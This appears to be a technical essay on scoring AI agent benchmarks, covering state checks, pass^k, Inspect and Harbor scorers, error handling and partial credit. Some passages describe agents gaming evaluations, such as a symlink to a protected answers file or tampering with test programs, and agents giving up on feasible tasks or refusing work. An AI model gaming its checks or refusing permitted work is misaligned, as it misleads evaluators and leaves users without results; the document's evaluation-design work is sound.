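Sometimes the correct outcome is no change. In one of Yao and colleagues' airline examples, a customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the airline's policy forbids. The agent should refuse and offer to cancel and rebook. If the customer declines, the database should stay unchanged, so a state check gives the same result for an agent that explained its refusal well and one that did nothing. Abrich mentions an audit that found τ-bench passed empty responses on some tasks.

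In WebArena, an agent given an impossible task should say so explicitly. For example, it should answer "N/A" if asked for the shop's telephone number, because the shop doesn't list one. OSWorld includes 30 tasks that are impossible, often because they involve a feature that the software has dropped or never had. The agent can use a special FAIL action to declare that a task is impossible.

Requiring an explicit answer for impossible tasks distinguishes refusing from doing nothing, but it rewards an agent that always refuses. In OSWorld, an agent that immediately chose FAIL on every task would get 30 of 369 right, or 8.1%. That beats 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024, the best of which scored 12.24%. WebArena's published success rates imply about 36 impossible tasks, so answering "N/A" to everything would score about 4.4%, compared with 5.05%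 for Google's text-bison-001, one of the models tested.

Separate scores for feasible and impossible tasks also show how the prompt's wording affects when an agent gives up. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to stop if it believed a task was impossible, it recognised 78% of the impossible tasks but also gave up on 55% of the feasible ones. Without that instruction, it recognised only 44% of the impossible tasks, but its overall score rose from 11.7% to 14.4%.

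### Changes by others

The order check works reliably only if the agent alone changes the database. Suppose a warehouse worker marks order 119 as shipped during the attempt. The check lists this as an unwanted change and fails a correct agent. Ignoring the status of order 119 would fix that, but then the excess attempt would pass. A better solution is to have the database record who made each change, so that the check can compare only the agent's changes.

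Benchmarks mostly avoid the problem by controlling what else can change the environment. WebArena uses its own copies of websites partly because live sites change unpredictably. Liang and colleagues run their tasks one at a time, since two agents working with the same calendar or mailbox could interfere with each other. A related problem is that an app may still be saving when the agent stops. The shopping checks in *OS-Omni* therefore reread the stored data until it stops changing, then score it.

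Some checks depend on things the agent doesn't control. An OSWorld task may depend on a figure that changes over time, such as how often other researchers have cited a paper, so the getter looks up the current figure at scoring time. In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, which imitate technical support, the simulated customer also has tools, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), so the final state depends on both the agent and the customer. A failed check may mean that the agent gave bad advice, or that the language model playing the customer didn't follow good advice.

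### Rules about how the agent does the task

The final database does not show whether the agent asked for confirmation before it cancelled an order. A benchmark can enforce such rules in its tools. If an agent in τ-bench tries to use a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error and changes nothing. The agent then cannot break the rule, but the benchmark no longer tests whether it would have followed the rule unprompted. Yao and colleagues left other rules to the agent. For example, the number of free bags depends on the customer's membership and cabin class. The booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters, but a wrong number shows up in the final database.

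The alternative is to score more than the final state. Zhou and colleagues define WebArena's reward over the agent's whole sequence of actions and states, *r*(*a*₁…*a*ₜ, *s*₁…*s*ₜ), although the program in the forum example reads only the last state. In the shop example, the environment could store each confirmation with a time, and an ordinary query could then check that order 118 was confirmed before it was cancelled. This works only for rules about conduct that leave a definite record, so a query could not check whether the agent had explained the refund clearly before asking.

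### Succeeding every time: pass^k

A state check makes it cheap to score many attempts at the same task, and for customer service the useful question is how often all of them succeed. Yao and colleagues call this *pass^k*, the chance that *k* attempts at a task all pass. If an evaluator makes *n* attempts and *c* of them pass, the estimate is:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The ratio is like the one in the pass@k formula, but it counts selections that contain only successes instead of only failures. With 8 attempts and 6 successes, pass^4 is C(6, 4)/C(8, 4) = 15/70 = 0.21, while pass@4 is 1.

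| *k* | pass^k | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Raising the success rate to the fourth power gives 0.75⁴ = 0.32. This method's estimates are too high on average for the same reason that the pass@k shortcut's are too low.

Two agents with the same average score can differ greatly on pass^k. Suppose one agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has an even chance on every task. Both score 50% on single attempts, but on pass^8 the first still scores 50% and the second scores 0.4%. GPT-4o passed about 61% of τ-bench's shop tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. So it solved some tasks very reliably and most of the others only some of the time.

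Scoring errors also add up over repeated attempts. If a check wrongly fails 2% of correct attempts at random, a perfect agent scores 98% on single attempts but only 85% on pass^8. Mistakes by the simulated customer have the same effect, so a low pass^k doesn't necessarily mean the agent is unreliable.

### Graders that can open files

Some results are too varied for a fixed program to check, so evaluators have also given model graders access to the environment. A screenshot is not enough because, as Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) point out in *StateAct*, different states can look the same on screen. For example, a grader that opens a spreadsheet file can tell whether a cell showing 1,240 contains a formula or just the typed number, and whether some of the rows it should add up are hidden.

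Their agent has such a checker built in. When the agent tries to finish, a separate model receives the task and can run commands and read files on the machine. It isn't shown the agent's messages or plan, so its judgment can't be influenced by a confident account of the work. It must also check the real result rather than rely on a file that the agent created on the side. In one case, the agent had downloaded a complete calendar file with 14 events, but the checker found only 8 in the calendar itself. The checker can send the agent back up to three times to fix such faults.

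On OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long desktop tasks, the checker still approved 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. These numbers slightly understate its performance, because they exclude faults that it found and the agent then fixed. Most of the faults it missed were wrong values. With access to the files, it could confirm that a figure was in the right cell of the right file, but it could not reliably tell whether the figure was correct, because it had no reference answer and could not reliably recompute the figure.

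The stored data can also be right while the screen is wrong. *StatePortal* (Peng, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of games and other graphical software, and requires an attempt to pass both a state check and a model's inspection of a screenshot. The model can overturn a pass but never a fail, so it can remove false passes but can also add false fails. It rejected 77 of 80 screens whose faults the state check could not detect. These screens were blank or partly covered by stripes, faults that are easy to see, so the result is little evidence of whether the model would notice a misplaced button or a wrong colour. In the same set of 200 images, the model wrongly rejected 4.9% of the good screens.

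### Environments and checks written by models

Writing state checks by hand is slow. Building OSWorld took about 1,800 hours of work, and some newer benchmarks reportedly took several hours per task. In 2026, several groups had models write the tasks, the checks and even the environments. The main difficulty is finding out whether the checks are right, and the groups differ most in how they tried to do so.

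In *EnvScaler*, Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) generated 191 environments and about 7,000 task scenarios, mainly as training material. A model writes each environment as a Python program with stored data, rules and about 19 tools. A second model then calls the tools, sometimes with requests that should fail, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. A third model reads the code and the resulting changes and judges whether the tool behaved correctly. Song and colleagues ran 100 of these tests on each environment and discarded any environment that passed fewer than 85%.

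For each task, a model also writes a list of conditions and a function that tests each one on the final state. The 100 tests check the tools, not these functions. As evidence that the functions work, Song and colleagues show that stronger models get higher scores. On 50 sampled scenarios, Qwen3-8B averaged 57.8, while the smaller Qwen3-4B, with reasoning switched off, averaged 37.5. But stronger models would still score higher even if many of the verdicts were wrong, as long as the errors did not favour the weaker model.

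A reference solution gives firmer evidence. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) introduces UI-Tau Bench, in which each generated task must have an action that runs and leaves the database exactly in the target state. This proves that the task is possible and that the check accepts a correct result. Pi and colleagues generated terminal tasks in the format of Terminal-Bench but left out the reference solutions, which they considered too hard to produce without human verification. Their generated tests check for an output file, its format and numbers within a tolerance. Without a reference solution, an attempt may fail these tests because it was wrong or because the task was impossible.

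Guan and colleagues used GPT-5.2 Pro to write the specifications for ComponentBench and Claude Code to build the pages. A person then did each of the 2,910 tasks twice, and the team corrected the ones that were broken or did not match their specification. This was practical because the average task takes a person under five seconds.

Longer tasks cost more. In STAGE-Claw, one model writes a task with its environment, target state and check, and an independent model reviews it, partly by building the environment twice and comparing the copies. Tasks needed 2.67 rounds of repair on average, and people then examined every accepted task. Each task took one to two hours and cost $35 to $40, and Liang and colleagues stopped at 40 tasks. The best of 11 models, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 77.1 out of 100 on them.

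*VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct test of generated checks. It uses 30 file-handling tasks from MCPMark, a benchmark that already has checks written by experts. For each task, models wrote a new check and example final states, including near misses that should fail, without access to the expert check. The new checks agreed with the expert checks on all 141 examples.

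Li and colleagues then had two agents attempt the tasks and compared the verdicts on the final states that the agents actually produced:

| Agent | Both pass | False pass | False fail | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 63 |
| Claude | 30 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Both, duplicates removed | 41 | 3 | 6 | 72 |

The generated and expert checks agreed in 113 of 122 cases, or 93%. Real attempts evidently contained faults and correct variations that were missing from the examples the models wrote, so perfect agreement on those examples is weak evidence that the checks work on real attempts. The errors also favoured the weaker agent. The generated checks passed 25% of GLM-5.2's final states and 68% of Claude's, while the expert checks passed 22% and 80%. This reduced the measured gap between the two agents from 57 points to 43.

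Li and colleagues repaired the checks that had produced the three false passes. They compared each faulty final state with a correct one from the stronger agent, and had a model turn the difference into two new test states, one with the fault and one without. The revised checks rejected all three faulty results, and their other verdicts did not change. However, the repair relied on expert checks to identify the false passes, and a new benchmark would not have expert checks. Database tasks were also harder. The models produced checks for 18 of the 21 tasks, and three of those checks agreed with the expert checks on less than 85% of the examples. For the remaining three tasks, the tools for reading the database did not return enough information to decide whether the agent had succeeded.

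## What evaluation frameworks had to change, from 2024

A state check needs an environment that still exists when scoring starts, and older evaluation software had little need to provide one. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, the program behind Hugging Face's first leaderboard, was built to test language models on text. Its scorers need only the target and the model's reply or token probabilities, so the evaluator can score an attempt at any time, on any computer.

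A harness for agents must also start a sandbox for each attempt, pass commands between the agent and the sandbox, and keep the sandbox running until the scorer has finished. Containers crash and commands hang, so it needs rules for when a missing result counts against the model. Inspect, a framework UK AISI released in 2024, does all of this. Harbor, from the Terminal-Bench team, makes the scorer part of the task and can run the scorer on a different machine from the agent.

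### Inspect's scorer interface

An Inspect scorer receives the target and the *task state*, which is Inspect's working record of the attempt, including the original input, the messages and the model's latest output. A text scorer compares that output with the target. The task state is not the final state of the environment, so a scorer that needs the final state calls `sandbox()` to reach the container, where `exec()` runs a command and `read_file()` fetches a file. In an example from Inspect's *Multiple Scorers*, the agent has to create a file called hello-world.txt. The scorer tries to read that file and gives 1 if it exists and 0 if not.

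In Inspect, a scorer returns a `Score`, which contains a value and some optional fields. In 2024, the optional fields were the extracted answer, an explanation and any other data the evaluator wanted in the log. Inspect has since added a field for the reason behind a verdict. The value is usually a number or one of Inspect's standard labels. UK AISI warns that other words need a rule for converting them to numbers. Without one, if a scorer returns "pass" for successful attempts, they all count as 0.

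To score order 118 this way, suppose the shop runs in its own container, named "shop". An invented command there, `export-shop`, writes all orders and balances to a file without timestamps. The target is the complete expected result: order 118 cancelled, order 119 open and $50 on the gift card. Without its import lines, the scorer is:

```python
@scorer(metrics=[accuracy()])
def order_118():
    async def score(state: TaskState, target: Target) -> Score:
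        shop = sandbox("shop")
        export = await shop.exec(["export-shop", "/tmp/after.json"])
        if not export.success:
            raise RuntimeError("Could not export the shop's database")

        after = json.loads(await shop.read_file("/tmp/after.json"))
        expected = json.loads(target.text)
        wrong = [field for field in expected.keys() | after.keys()
                 if after.get(field) != expected.get(field)]

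        return Score(
            value=INCORRECT if wrong else CORRECT,
            explanation=f"Wrong fields: {wrong}",
            metadata={"database": after},
        )
    return score
```

The list `wrong` contains the name of every field that differs from the target, so the scorer passes the correct attempt and fails the other two. The code never uses `state`, so the agent's "Done" has no effect on the score.

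The command writes to a file because `exec()` returns at most 10 MB of output by default. According to UK AISI, the built-in sandboxes silently drop the beginning of longer output, so a check that searched it for unwanted changes could miss some. `read_file()` also has a limit, but it raises an error when a file exceeds it.

During scoring, only the commands that the scorer requests run in the container. The comparison runs in the harness, where the agent can neither read the target nor change the code. An agent could still tamper with a program in its own container, which is a good reason to run the shop in a separate container.

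### The sandbox after the agent stops

According to Inspect's *Sandboxes*, Inspect creates a sandbox at the start of an attempt and removes it after the scorers have run. A scorer can therefore send a request to a web server that the agent started, which it could not do from saved files alone. But a background program that the agent left running may still be changing files while the scorer reads them.

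Reading an agent's files also carries a risk. Inspect used to use special privileges to read files from Docker containers. An agent could have replaced its output file with a link to a protected file, and Inspect would have followed the link. If the protected file contained the answers, the scorer would have received a correct answer from a file the agent could not open. According to Inspect's *Changelog*, version 0.3.286, released on 28 October 2026, reads files as the container's default user instead. In some containers that user is root, which has full privileges, so it is safer for a scorer to read the agent's work as the agent's own user.

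### Scoring the same attempt again

Running an agent is usually the expensive part of an evaluation, so evaluators want to correct a scorer without rerunning the agent. Inspect's *Scoring Workflow* explains how to run the agent with scoring switched off, then apply one or more scorers to the saved log. In one example, four different model graders score the same set of answers. By default, Inspect writes the new scores beside the old ones in a new file, so evaluators can compare them.

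A log is enough for text scorers and for graders that read only the transcript. The order-118 scorer also needs the shop's database, but Inspect removes the shop's container after the attempt, so the scorer above saves the exported database as metadata. If the evaluator later decides that another final state is also acceptable, a short program can repeat the comparison using the saved copy.

A transcript leaves out the files an agent worked on. In Harbor, an evaluator can take the conversation from a finished attempt and continue it on another computer, for example to ask the agent why it chose a particular approach. Without the files, the agent can discuss its work but can't open it.

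SWE-bench largely avoids this problem. An evaluator can rebuild the changed code from the original repository and the patch, and so can run new tests on an old patch. Changes to a shop database or a server's configuration leave no such compact record unless the task's designer arranges for one.

### Harbor's separation of running and checking

A Harbor task is a folder with the same parts as a Terminal-Bench task, except that the reference solution is optional. In the basic setup described in Harbor's *Task Structure*, the harness waits for the agent to stop, then copies the tests into the agent's container and runs them there. A test script writes the result to a file as one number or several named numbers. The agent and the tests have separate time limits.

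Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* explains that in the first version of Terminal-Bench, a program in the benchmark's own code read the test output and turned it into a pass or a fail. Harbor tasks instead produce their own scores, which can lie between 0 and 1. They also don't depend on Harbor, so other software can run them. For example, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* shows how to use them in training, with the test script's score as the reward.

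When tests run in the agent's container, the test script often has to install software first, and the installation can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's work. The agent may also have changed programs that the tests rely on. Harbor (2026) announced on 15 May that tasks could run their tests in a second sandbox, which can have its own software and memory limit. Harbor now recommends this arrangement and plans to make it the default.

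The second sandbox receives only the files that the task lists. It can't see running programs, so a task that asks for a working server has to record evidence of it before the first sandbox disappears. Harbor's *Artifact Collection* gives the order of events, which for the shop would be:

1. The agent stops, and Harbor copies the listed files from its container.
2. Harbor stops that container, so that no leftover program can interfere with the remaining evidence.
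3. A command in the shop's container writes the database to a file, and Harbor copies the file.
4. Harbor removes the old containers, builds the second sandbox, puts the files in their original locations and runs the test script.

Evaluators can also use these saved files to score old attempts again. Harbor's *Regrade* describes a command that runs a new test script on the files from finished attempts and reports how many scores changed. The command leaves the original results unchanged and, as Harbor notes, adds no agent costs.

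Suppose the first check for order 118 ignored order 119, so the excess attempt passed. If the task saved the whole database, the evaluator can add the missing condition and regrade every attempt. If it saved only order 118 and the card balance, the evaluator has to rerun the agent, and the new attempts may go differently. Saving more than the first check needs is therefore safer. The evaluator also has to confirm that the files were saved, because a failure to copy one does not stop the attempt. Harbor records the failure in a list of collected files and does not regrade an attempt if a required file is missing. It can't yet regrade tasks with several steps.

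### Several scorers on one attempt

A single scorer rarely covers everything that matters about an agent's work. For order 118, an evaluator could check the state of the database, use a text scorer to look for the new balance in the reply, and use a model grader to judge whether the agent asked for confirmation. Inspect accepts a list of scorers and stores each result separately. Tools that display only one number use the first metric of the first scorer, unless the evaluator chooses another.

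Separate results show more clearly than a combined score, such as τ-bench's, why an attempt failed.

Inspect's `cascade()` combines scorers in the opposite way, to save money. It runs them in order and stops at the first that gives full marks. For example, an exact match can settle the easy cases, leaving the model grader to judge only answers with different wording. A later scorer can turn a fail into a pass, but it never runs after a pass, so every false pass from an early scorer is final. This makes it unsafe to start with a search for the target anywhere in the reply, though exact match is usually a safe first step.

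### Whose failure it was

An attempt can end without a correct result for reasons unrelated to the model. Inspect's *Scoring Policy* lets a scorer return a verdict, raise an error, or mark the attempt as *unscored*, and only a verdict affects accuracy.

| What happened | What Inspect records | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave a wrong answer | incorrect | counts as 0 |
| The model left out the required "ANSWER:" line | incorrect, with the reason | counts as 0 |
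| The container died during scoring | error | left out |
| The grader's reply contained no readable grade | unscored, with the reason | left out |

The second and fourth rows are both formatting mistakes, one by the model under test and the other by the grader. Following the answer format is part of the tested model's task, but the grader is only there to measure the answer, so its formatting mistake isn't evidence about the answer. Errors also include faults in the task, such as a mathematics question whose target answer the scorer can't parse.

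A test timeout is harder to assign. If the model's program contains an endless loop, the tests never finish and the model should fail. But the same thing can appear to happen when the sandbox stops responding. Inspect therefore lets the sandbox software attach a reason to a timeout:

- **"command"**: the command itself ran past its deadline.
- **"no_response"**: the sandbox software stopped waiting for a reply, and the command may or may not still be running.
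- **"unknown"**: the sandbox software can't tell which of these happened.

The recommended scorer for code counts a "command" timeout as a wrong answer and raises an error for the other two kinds. Some sandboxes give no reason for a timeout, and the scorer counts those timeouts as wrong answers too, as code scorers did with every timeout before this feature existed. A stricter scorer would count only "command" timeouts against the model, but more attempts would then end in errors.

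Faults in the framework's own scorers are the hardest to notice because the scores they produce look normal. Before version 0.3.264 (16 September 2026), Inspect marked a multiple-choice answer as incorrect if the model put the letter in bold. Until 6 October, its exact-match and F1 scorers gave full marks when normalisation removed the whole target, which can happen if the target is only an article or a punctuation mark. A model's score on the same test can therefore change with the framework version, so evaluators should publish the version number with the results.

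### The denominator

Inspect's documentation works through a run of four attempts:

| Attempt | What happened | Score | In the denominator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct answer | 1 | yes |
| 2 | Incorrect answer | 0 | yes |
| 3 | Error during scoring | none | no |
| 4 | Unreadable verdict from the grader | unscored | no |

The accuracy is 1/2 because only two attempts have a verdict. Inspect stops at the first error by default, so the evaluator has to let the run continue to get this result.

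Suppose attempt 3 broke down earlier, while the agent was still working. The `score_on_error` option runs the scorer on whatever the agent had done by then. If the agent had cancelled order 118 but not yet paid the refund, it would fail the state check, so attempt 3 would count as incorrect and the accuracy would fall to 1/3. The option does not help when the scorer itself is broken, because the scorer still produces no verdict.

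Which figure is fairer depends on why the attempt broke down. If the agent used up all the memory, a user would have been left without a result, so it makes sense to count a failure. If the model provider's service was down, the error is weak evidence about the model. Either way, the two missing verdicts leave a lot of uncertainty, because the accuracy would be 1/4 if both attempts had failed and 3/4 if both had succeeded.

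Whether an evaluation leaves out crashed attempts or counts them as failures can change a ranking. Suppose agents A and B each make 100 attempts. A passes 60, fails 20 and crashes on 20, while B passes 66, fails 34 and never crashes. Leaving out the crashes gives A 75% and B 66%. Counting them as failures lowers A to 60%, which puts B ahead.

Retrying after errors can favour an agent that crashes because of its own mistakes. Inspect's *Handling Errors* warns that tasks which trigger such a bug get extra chances to succeed. If an agent passes a task 40% of the time, fails it 40% of the time and crashes 20% of the time, a single retry after each crash raises its success rate from 40% to 48% (0.40 + 0.20 × 0.40). Inspect recommends comparing retried attempts with the rest afterwards. Inspect can also rerun the whole attempt when the grader's service returns an error, which gives the tested model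 a second try.

By default, Inspect scores whatever an agent produced before the model refused to continue. Evaluators can treat refusals as errors instead, but this leaves the refused tasks out of the accuracy calculation unless `score_on_error` is on. With those tasks excluded, a model that refuses half the tasks and solves 60% of the rest would score 60% instead of 30%. The higher figure may be useful for estimating what the model can do, but a user would get only 30% of the tasks done.

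Inspect reports how many results were scored and unscored, and records errors with the individual attempts. These totals can still leave out unscored attempts when there are several attempts per task, because Inspect averages the attempts at each task before counting. If one of two attempts at a task passes and the other is unscored, the task gets a 1 and the unscored total stays at 0. To find every unscored attempt, the evaluator has to check each attempt's score.

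## Partial credit for long tasks, from 2024

A state check for order 118 gives 0 both to an agent that changes nothing and to one that cancels the order but stops before paying the refund. Newer tasks can take a skilled person hours, and an agent can do most of the work and still get 0. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which proposes measures of agents' reliability, compares an agent that completes 8 of 10 subtasks with one that completes 1. Pass-or-fail scoring gives both agents 0, while *partial credit*, a score between failure and full success, gives the first agent a higher score.

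### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a task has ten steps that the agent must complete in order. It succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and the attempt ends at the first failure. The chance of full success is *p*¹⁰. To complete step 3, the agent has to succeed at steps 1, 2 and 3, which has probability *p*³, and the same reasoning applies to every other step. The average share of the steps it completes is therefore:

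average share = (*p* + *p*² + … + *p*¹⁰) / 10

| Success per step | Full success | Average share completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 15% |
| 90% | 35% | 59% |
| 95% | 60% | 76% |

An agent whose success rate per step rises from 50% to 60% gets noticeably further on average, but if an evaluator runs 20 attempts before and 20 after the improvement, the pass rate will most likely be 0 both times. When the success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, the pass rate is the more sensitive measure, rising by 25 percentage points while the average share of steps completed rises by 18. The pass rate is therefore least informative when tasks are far too hard for the agents. *Beyond pass@1* recommends a weighted share of completed subtasks as the main measure when strict success rates are close to zero.

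This calculation simplifies real tasks, in which agents can go back and repair mistakes and some steps are much harder than others. Designers also have to decide what counts as a step and how much credit to give for it.

### Checkpoints with a bonus for finishing

Some benchmarks already gave credit for intermediate results. According to *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026), AgentBoard measured progress through hand-written subgoals, and WebCanvas scored the key states that an agent reached on a website. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to office work in a simulated small software company, which has its own websites and language models playing the colleagues. Each of its 175 tasks has *checkpoints*, intermediate results worth a set number of points. Most of the checks are ordinary programs that inspect files, websites or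 the agent's actions, but 51 tasks also use a model grader.

The score combines the points with a bonus for finishing:

score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passes every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

In one task, the agent manages a sprint, a short period of planned work, for a software project. Xu and colleagues score an attempt like this:

| Checkpoint | Points earned | Points available |
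|---|---|---|
| Move unfinished work to the next sprint | 2 | 2 |
| Notify the people responsible | 1 | 1 |
| Download the code and measure how much of it the tests cover | 1 | 2 |
| Write and share a report | 0 | 2 |
| Revise the report after the manager's feedback | 0 | 1 |

The agent downloaded the code but failed to run the measurement, so it got one of those two points. It earned 4 of 8 points in total, so its score was 0.5 × 4/8 + 0 = 0.25.

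With 7 of the 8 points, it would have scored 0.44, and the last point would have raised the score to 1. An unfinished attempt always scores below 0.5.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. The scoring formula implies that it earned about 48% of the points on average, and about 26% on the tasks it failed. Partial credit therefore added some information about the failures, but most of them were not near misses.

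### A tree of requirements

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) divides tasks much more finely. Agents have to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without looking at the original code. Each paper has a tree-shaped rubric. The top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions. Below it are individual contributions, then experiments, and so on down to small requirements that an expert could each check in under 15 minutes. There are 8,316 of these small requirements across the 20 papers. Starace and colleagues wrote each rubric with one of the paper's authors, and the agent does not see it.

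When the agent stops, the harness copies its code to a fresh machine and runs it there, which helps distinguish real results from ones the agent typed in. A model grader then marks each of the smallest requirements as pass or fail. Each requires either that the agent has written the right code, that the code has run, or that the results match the paper. Every requirement has a weight, and the score of each higher requirement is the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

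For example, a hypothetical paper has two experiments. In each experiment, writing the code has a weight of 1, running it successfully has a weight of 1, and matching the paper's results has a weight of 2.

| Experiment | Weight | Code written | Code ran | Results match | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 3 | pass | pass | fail | (1 + 1)/4 = 0.50 |
| Comparison | 1 | pass | fail | fail | 1/4 = 0.25 |

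replication score = (3 × 0.50 + 1 × 0.25) / (3 + 1) = 0.44

The agent gets 44% without reproducing any results. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that matching results would be enough to define a replication, but they added the other two kinds of requirement so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved.

Grading by hand took tens of hours per paper, so the benchmark depends on its model grader. To test the grader, Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers themselves and compared their grades with the model's on each requirement. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random grading, and cost about $66 per submission. The larger o1 reached 0.84 and cost about $830. o3-mini's accuracy was also 83%, so its grades differed from the human ones on about one requirement in six. The test did not include submissions written to mislead the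 grader.

The best agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, machine learning PhDs and PhD students scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts at each paper. OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6% on the same three papers. The human result makes the scale easier to interpret, because even experts fell well short of 100%.

### Scaling a measurement

Some tasks need no list of steps because the result is a number that can keep improving. RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark from the evaluation organisation METR, has seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research engineering. The agent starts with a working but poor solution, and the designers have a good reference solution. The score places the agent's result on a scale between the two:

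scaled score = (agent's result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

Suppose a task is to speed up a program that takes 100 seconds, and the reference solution cuts this to 40. An agent that cuts it to 55 seconds scores (55 − 100)/(40 − 100) = 0.75. An agent that cuts it to 30 seconds scores 1.17, since a score above 1 means the agent beat the reference.

This scheme lets the agent use any method and makes results in seconds comparable with other measures, such as prediction error. But the scores depend on how good the reference solution is. If the designers had found a 20-second solution, the 55-second program would score only 0.56. Equal gains in score can also require very different amounts of work, because the first 20 seconds are often easier to save than the last 5.

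According to Starace and colleagues, most RE-Bench tasks let the agent measure its own result with a scoring function as it works. They argue that no such function could cover everything involved in replicating a paper, so they used a rubric.

### Medals from human competitions

Another way to make a score meaningful is to compare it with human results. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses 75 competitions from Kaggle, a site where teams compete to build the most accurate predictive models. Each competition has its own measure of accuracy or error, so averaging the raw scores would make little sense. Instead, the scorer finds where the agent's submission would have ranked among the human teams and applies Kaggle's rules for awarding bronze, silver and gold medals.

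The medal thresholds depend on the number of teams in the competition. With at least 1,000 teams, bronze requires a place in the top 10% and silver the top 5%. With fewer than 250 teams, the cutoffs are 40% and 20%. The main result is the share of attempts that earn any medal. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview earned a medal in 16.9% of its attempts and beat the median human team in 29.4% of them.

A medal threshold is still a pass-or-fail rule, with the pass mark set by human competitors, and it can hide how well a submission did. *MLE-World* (2026), which uses 17 of these competitions, describes an image competition in which 150 teams had a perfect score of 1. A submission scoring 0.99996 ranked above 87.7% of the teams but won no medal. Twelve of the 17 competitions never produced a gold medal, and one competition with a small leaderboard produced more than half of all golds. *MLE-World* therefore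 uses percentile rank as its main measure, which gives credit for every team the agent beats.

*AgencyBench* (2026) also turns graded scores back into pass or fail. Its scorers mark an agent's work from 0 to 10, and a score of 6 or higher passes. This makes the results easy to compare, but work with substantial faults can pass. The pass mark also has to match the task's instructions. Anthropic describes METR tasks that asked agents to reach a stated score even though the scorer required them to exceed it. This penalised models that followed the instructions exactly.

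### What half a task is worth

Points for early steps can reward preparation that is useless by itself. In one of Xu and colleagues' tasks, the agent must collect figures on the company's projects and post a summary for its colleagues. One of the five points is for opening the page that shows the figures, so an agent that opens the page and stops scores 10%. PaperBench has a similar problem on a larger scale. o1 scored 43.4% on a cheaper version that grades only whether the code looks right. It scored 24.4% with the same scaffold on the full benchmark, where the code also had to run and produce the right results.

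Choosing the weights also takes judgement. If matching results had a weight of 6 instead of 2 in the invented paper above, the same work would score 22% instead of 44%. Xu and colleagues had someone other than the task's writer review its points for consistency, and PaperBench weights requirements by importance rather than difficulty. Both are sensible precautions, but another careful designer could still choose different weights. To avoid fixed weights, evaluators can ask experts to judge the whole project, at much greater cost.

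Checkpoints can also penalise a good solution. For example, an agent might fetch the company's figures through the software's programming interface and miss a checkpoint for opening the page. Xu and colleagues' scoring restores full credit when the finished work is sound but a check has misjudged an intermediate step. An agent that takes an unexpected route and then fails near the end can still lose credit for steps it completed.

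The most serious objection to partial credit for agents that change things is that half the work can be worse than none. In a fourth attempt at the gift-card refund, the *unfinished attempt*, the agent cancels order 118 but refunds nothing. This table compares three ways to score it. The first gives one point each for cancelling order 118, having $50 on the card and keeping order 119 open. The second gives points only for the two requested changes, and none at all unless order 119 stays open. The third gives credit only if everything is right.

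| Attempt | Three equal points | Order 119 must stay open | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Empty | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Excess | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Unfinished | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |

The first rule gives the empty attempt a third of the credit for something that was already true at the start. It also gives the excess attempt two thirds, although the agent cancelled an order the customer wanted. The second rule fixes both faults but still ranks the unfinished attempt above the empty one. The customer would reverse that ranking, because after the empty attempt they still have an order on its way, while after the unfinished one they have neither the goods nor the $40. For this task, all-or-nothing scoring is better, and a negative score for the unfinished attempt would be reasonable.

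UK AISI's Inspect gives a partly correct attempt 0.5 by default, which would misscore the unfinished attempt in the same way. It also lets scorers return any number, such as 0.6, so an evaluator can match the credit to the task.

Anthropic recommends partial credit, using the example of a support agent that identifies the customer's problem and verifies who they are but fails to process the refund. Anthropic calls this "meaningfully better" than failing immediately. That is reasonable, since a human colleague could take over from there and the customer has lost nothing. By contrast, the agent that cancels order 118 first has made a change that somebody now has to fix. Credit for an unfinished task should therefore depend on the state the agent leaves things in, as well as how many steps it completed.

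### Conditions, audits and separate reports

Some designers limit these problems by requiring certain checks to pass before they give partial credit. *Bank-World* (2026), which tests agents on banking work, requires all the program-based checks to pass in six of its conversational tasks, so partial credit in those tasks depends only on the remaining rubric criteria. For order 118, an evaluator could likewise require the database to be correct before giving points for a clear explanation and a polite reply.

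The desktop tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take a person a median of about 1.6 hours and have an average of 27 checkpoints each. All the checkpoints apply to the final state, and the agent can satisfy them in any order, so it does not lose points for an unusual approach. Reviewers looked for checks that an agent could pass without doing the work. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the check covers only the places along the way, a driving route can earn the points. Reviewers also looked for checks that reject correct answers, for example because of harmless formatting.

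*OSWorld 2.0* also reports some harmful side effects separately from the score. In one case, an agent uploaded a software project but included a secret access key from one of its files. Scoring the leak as one more checkpoint would have made it look like a small deduction.

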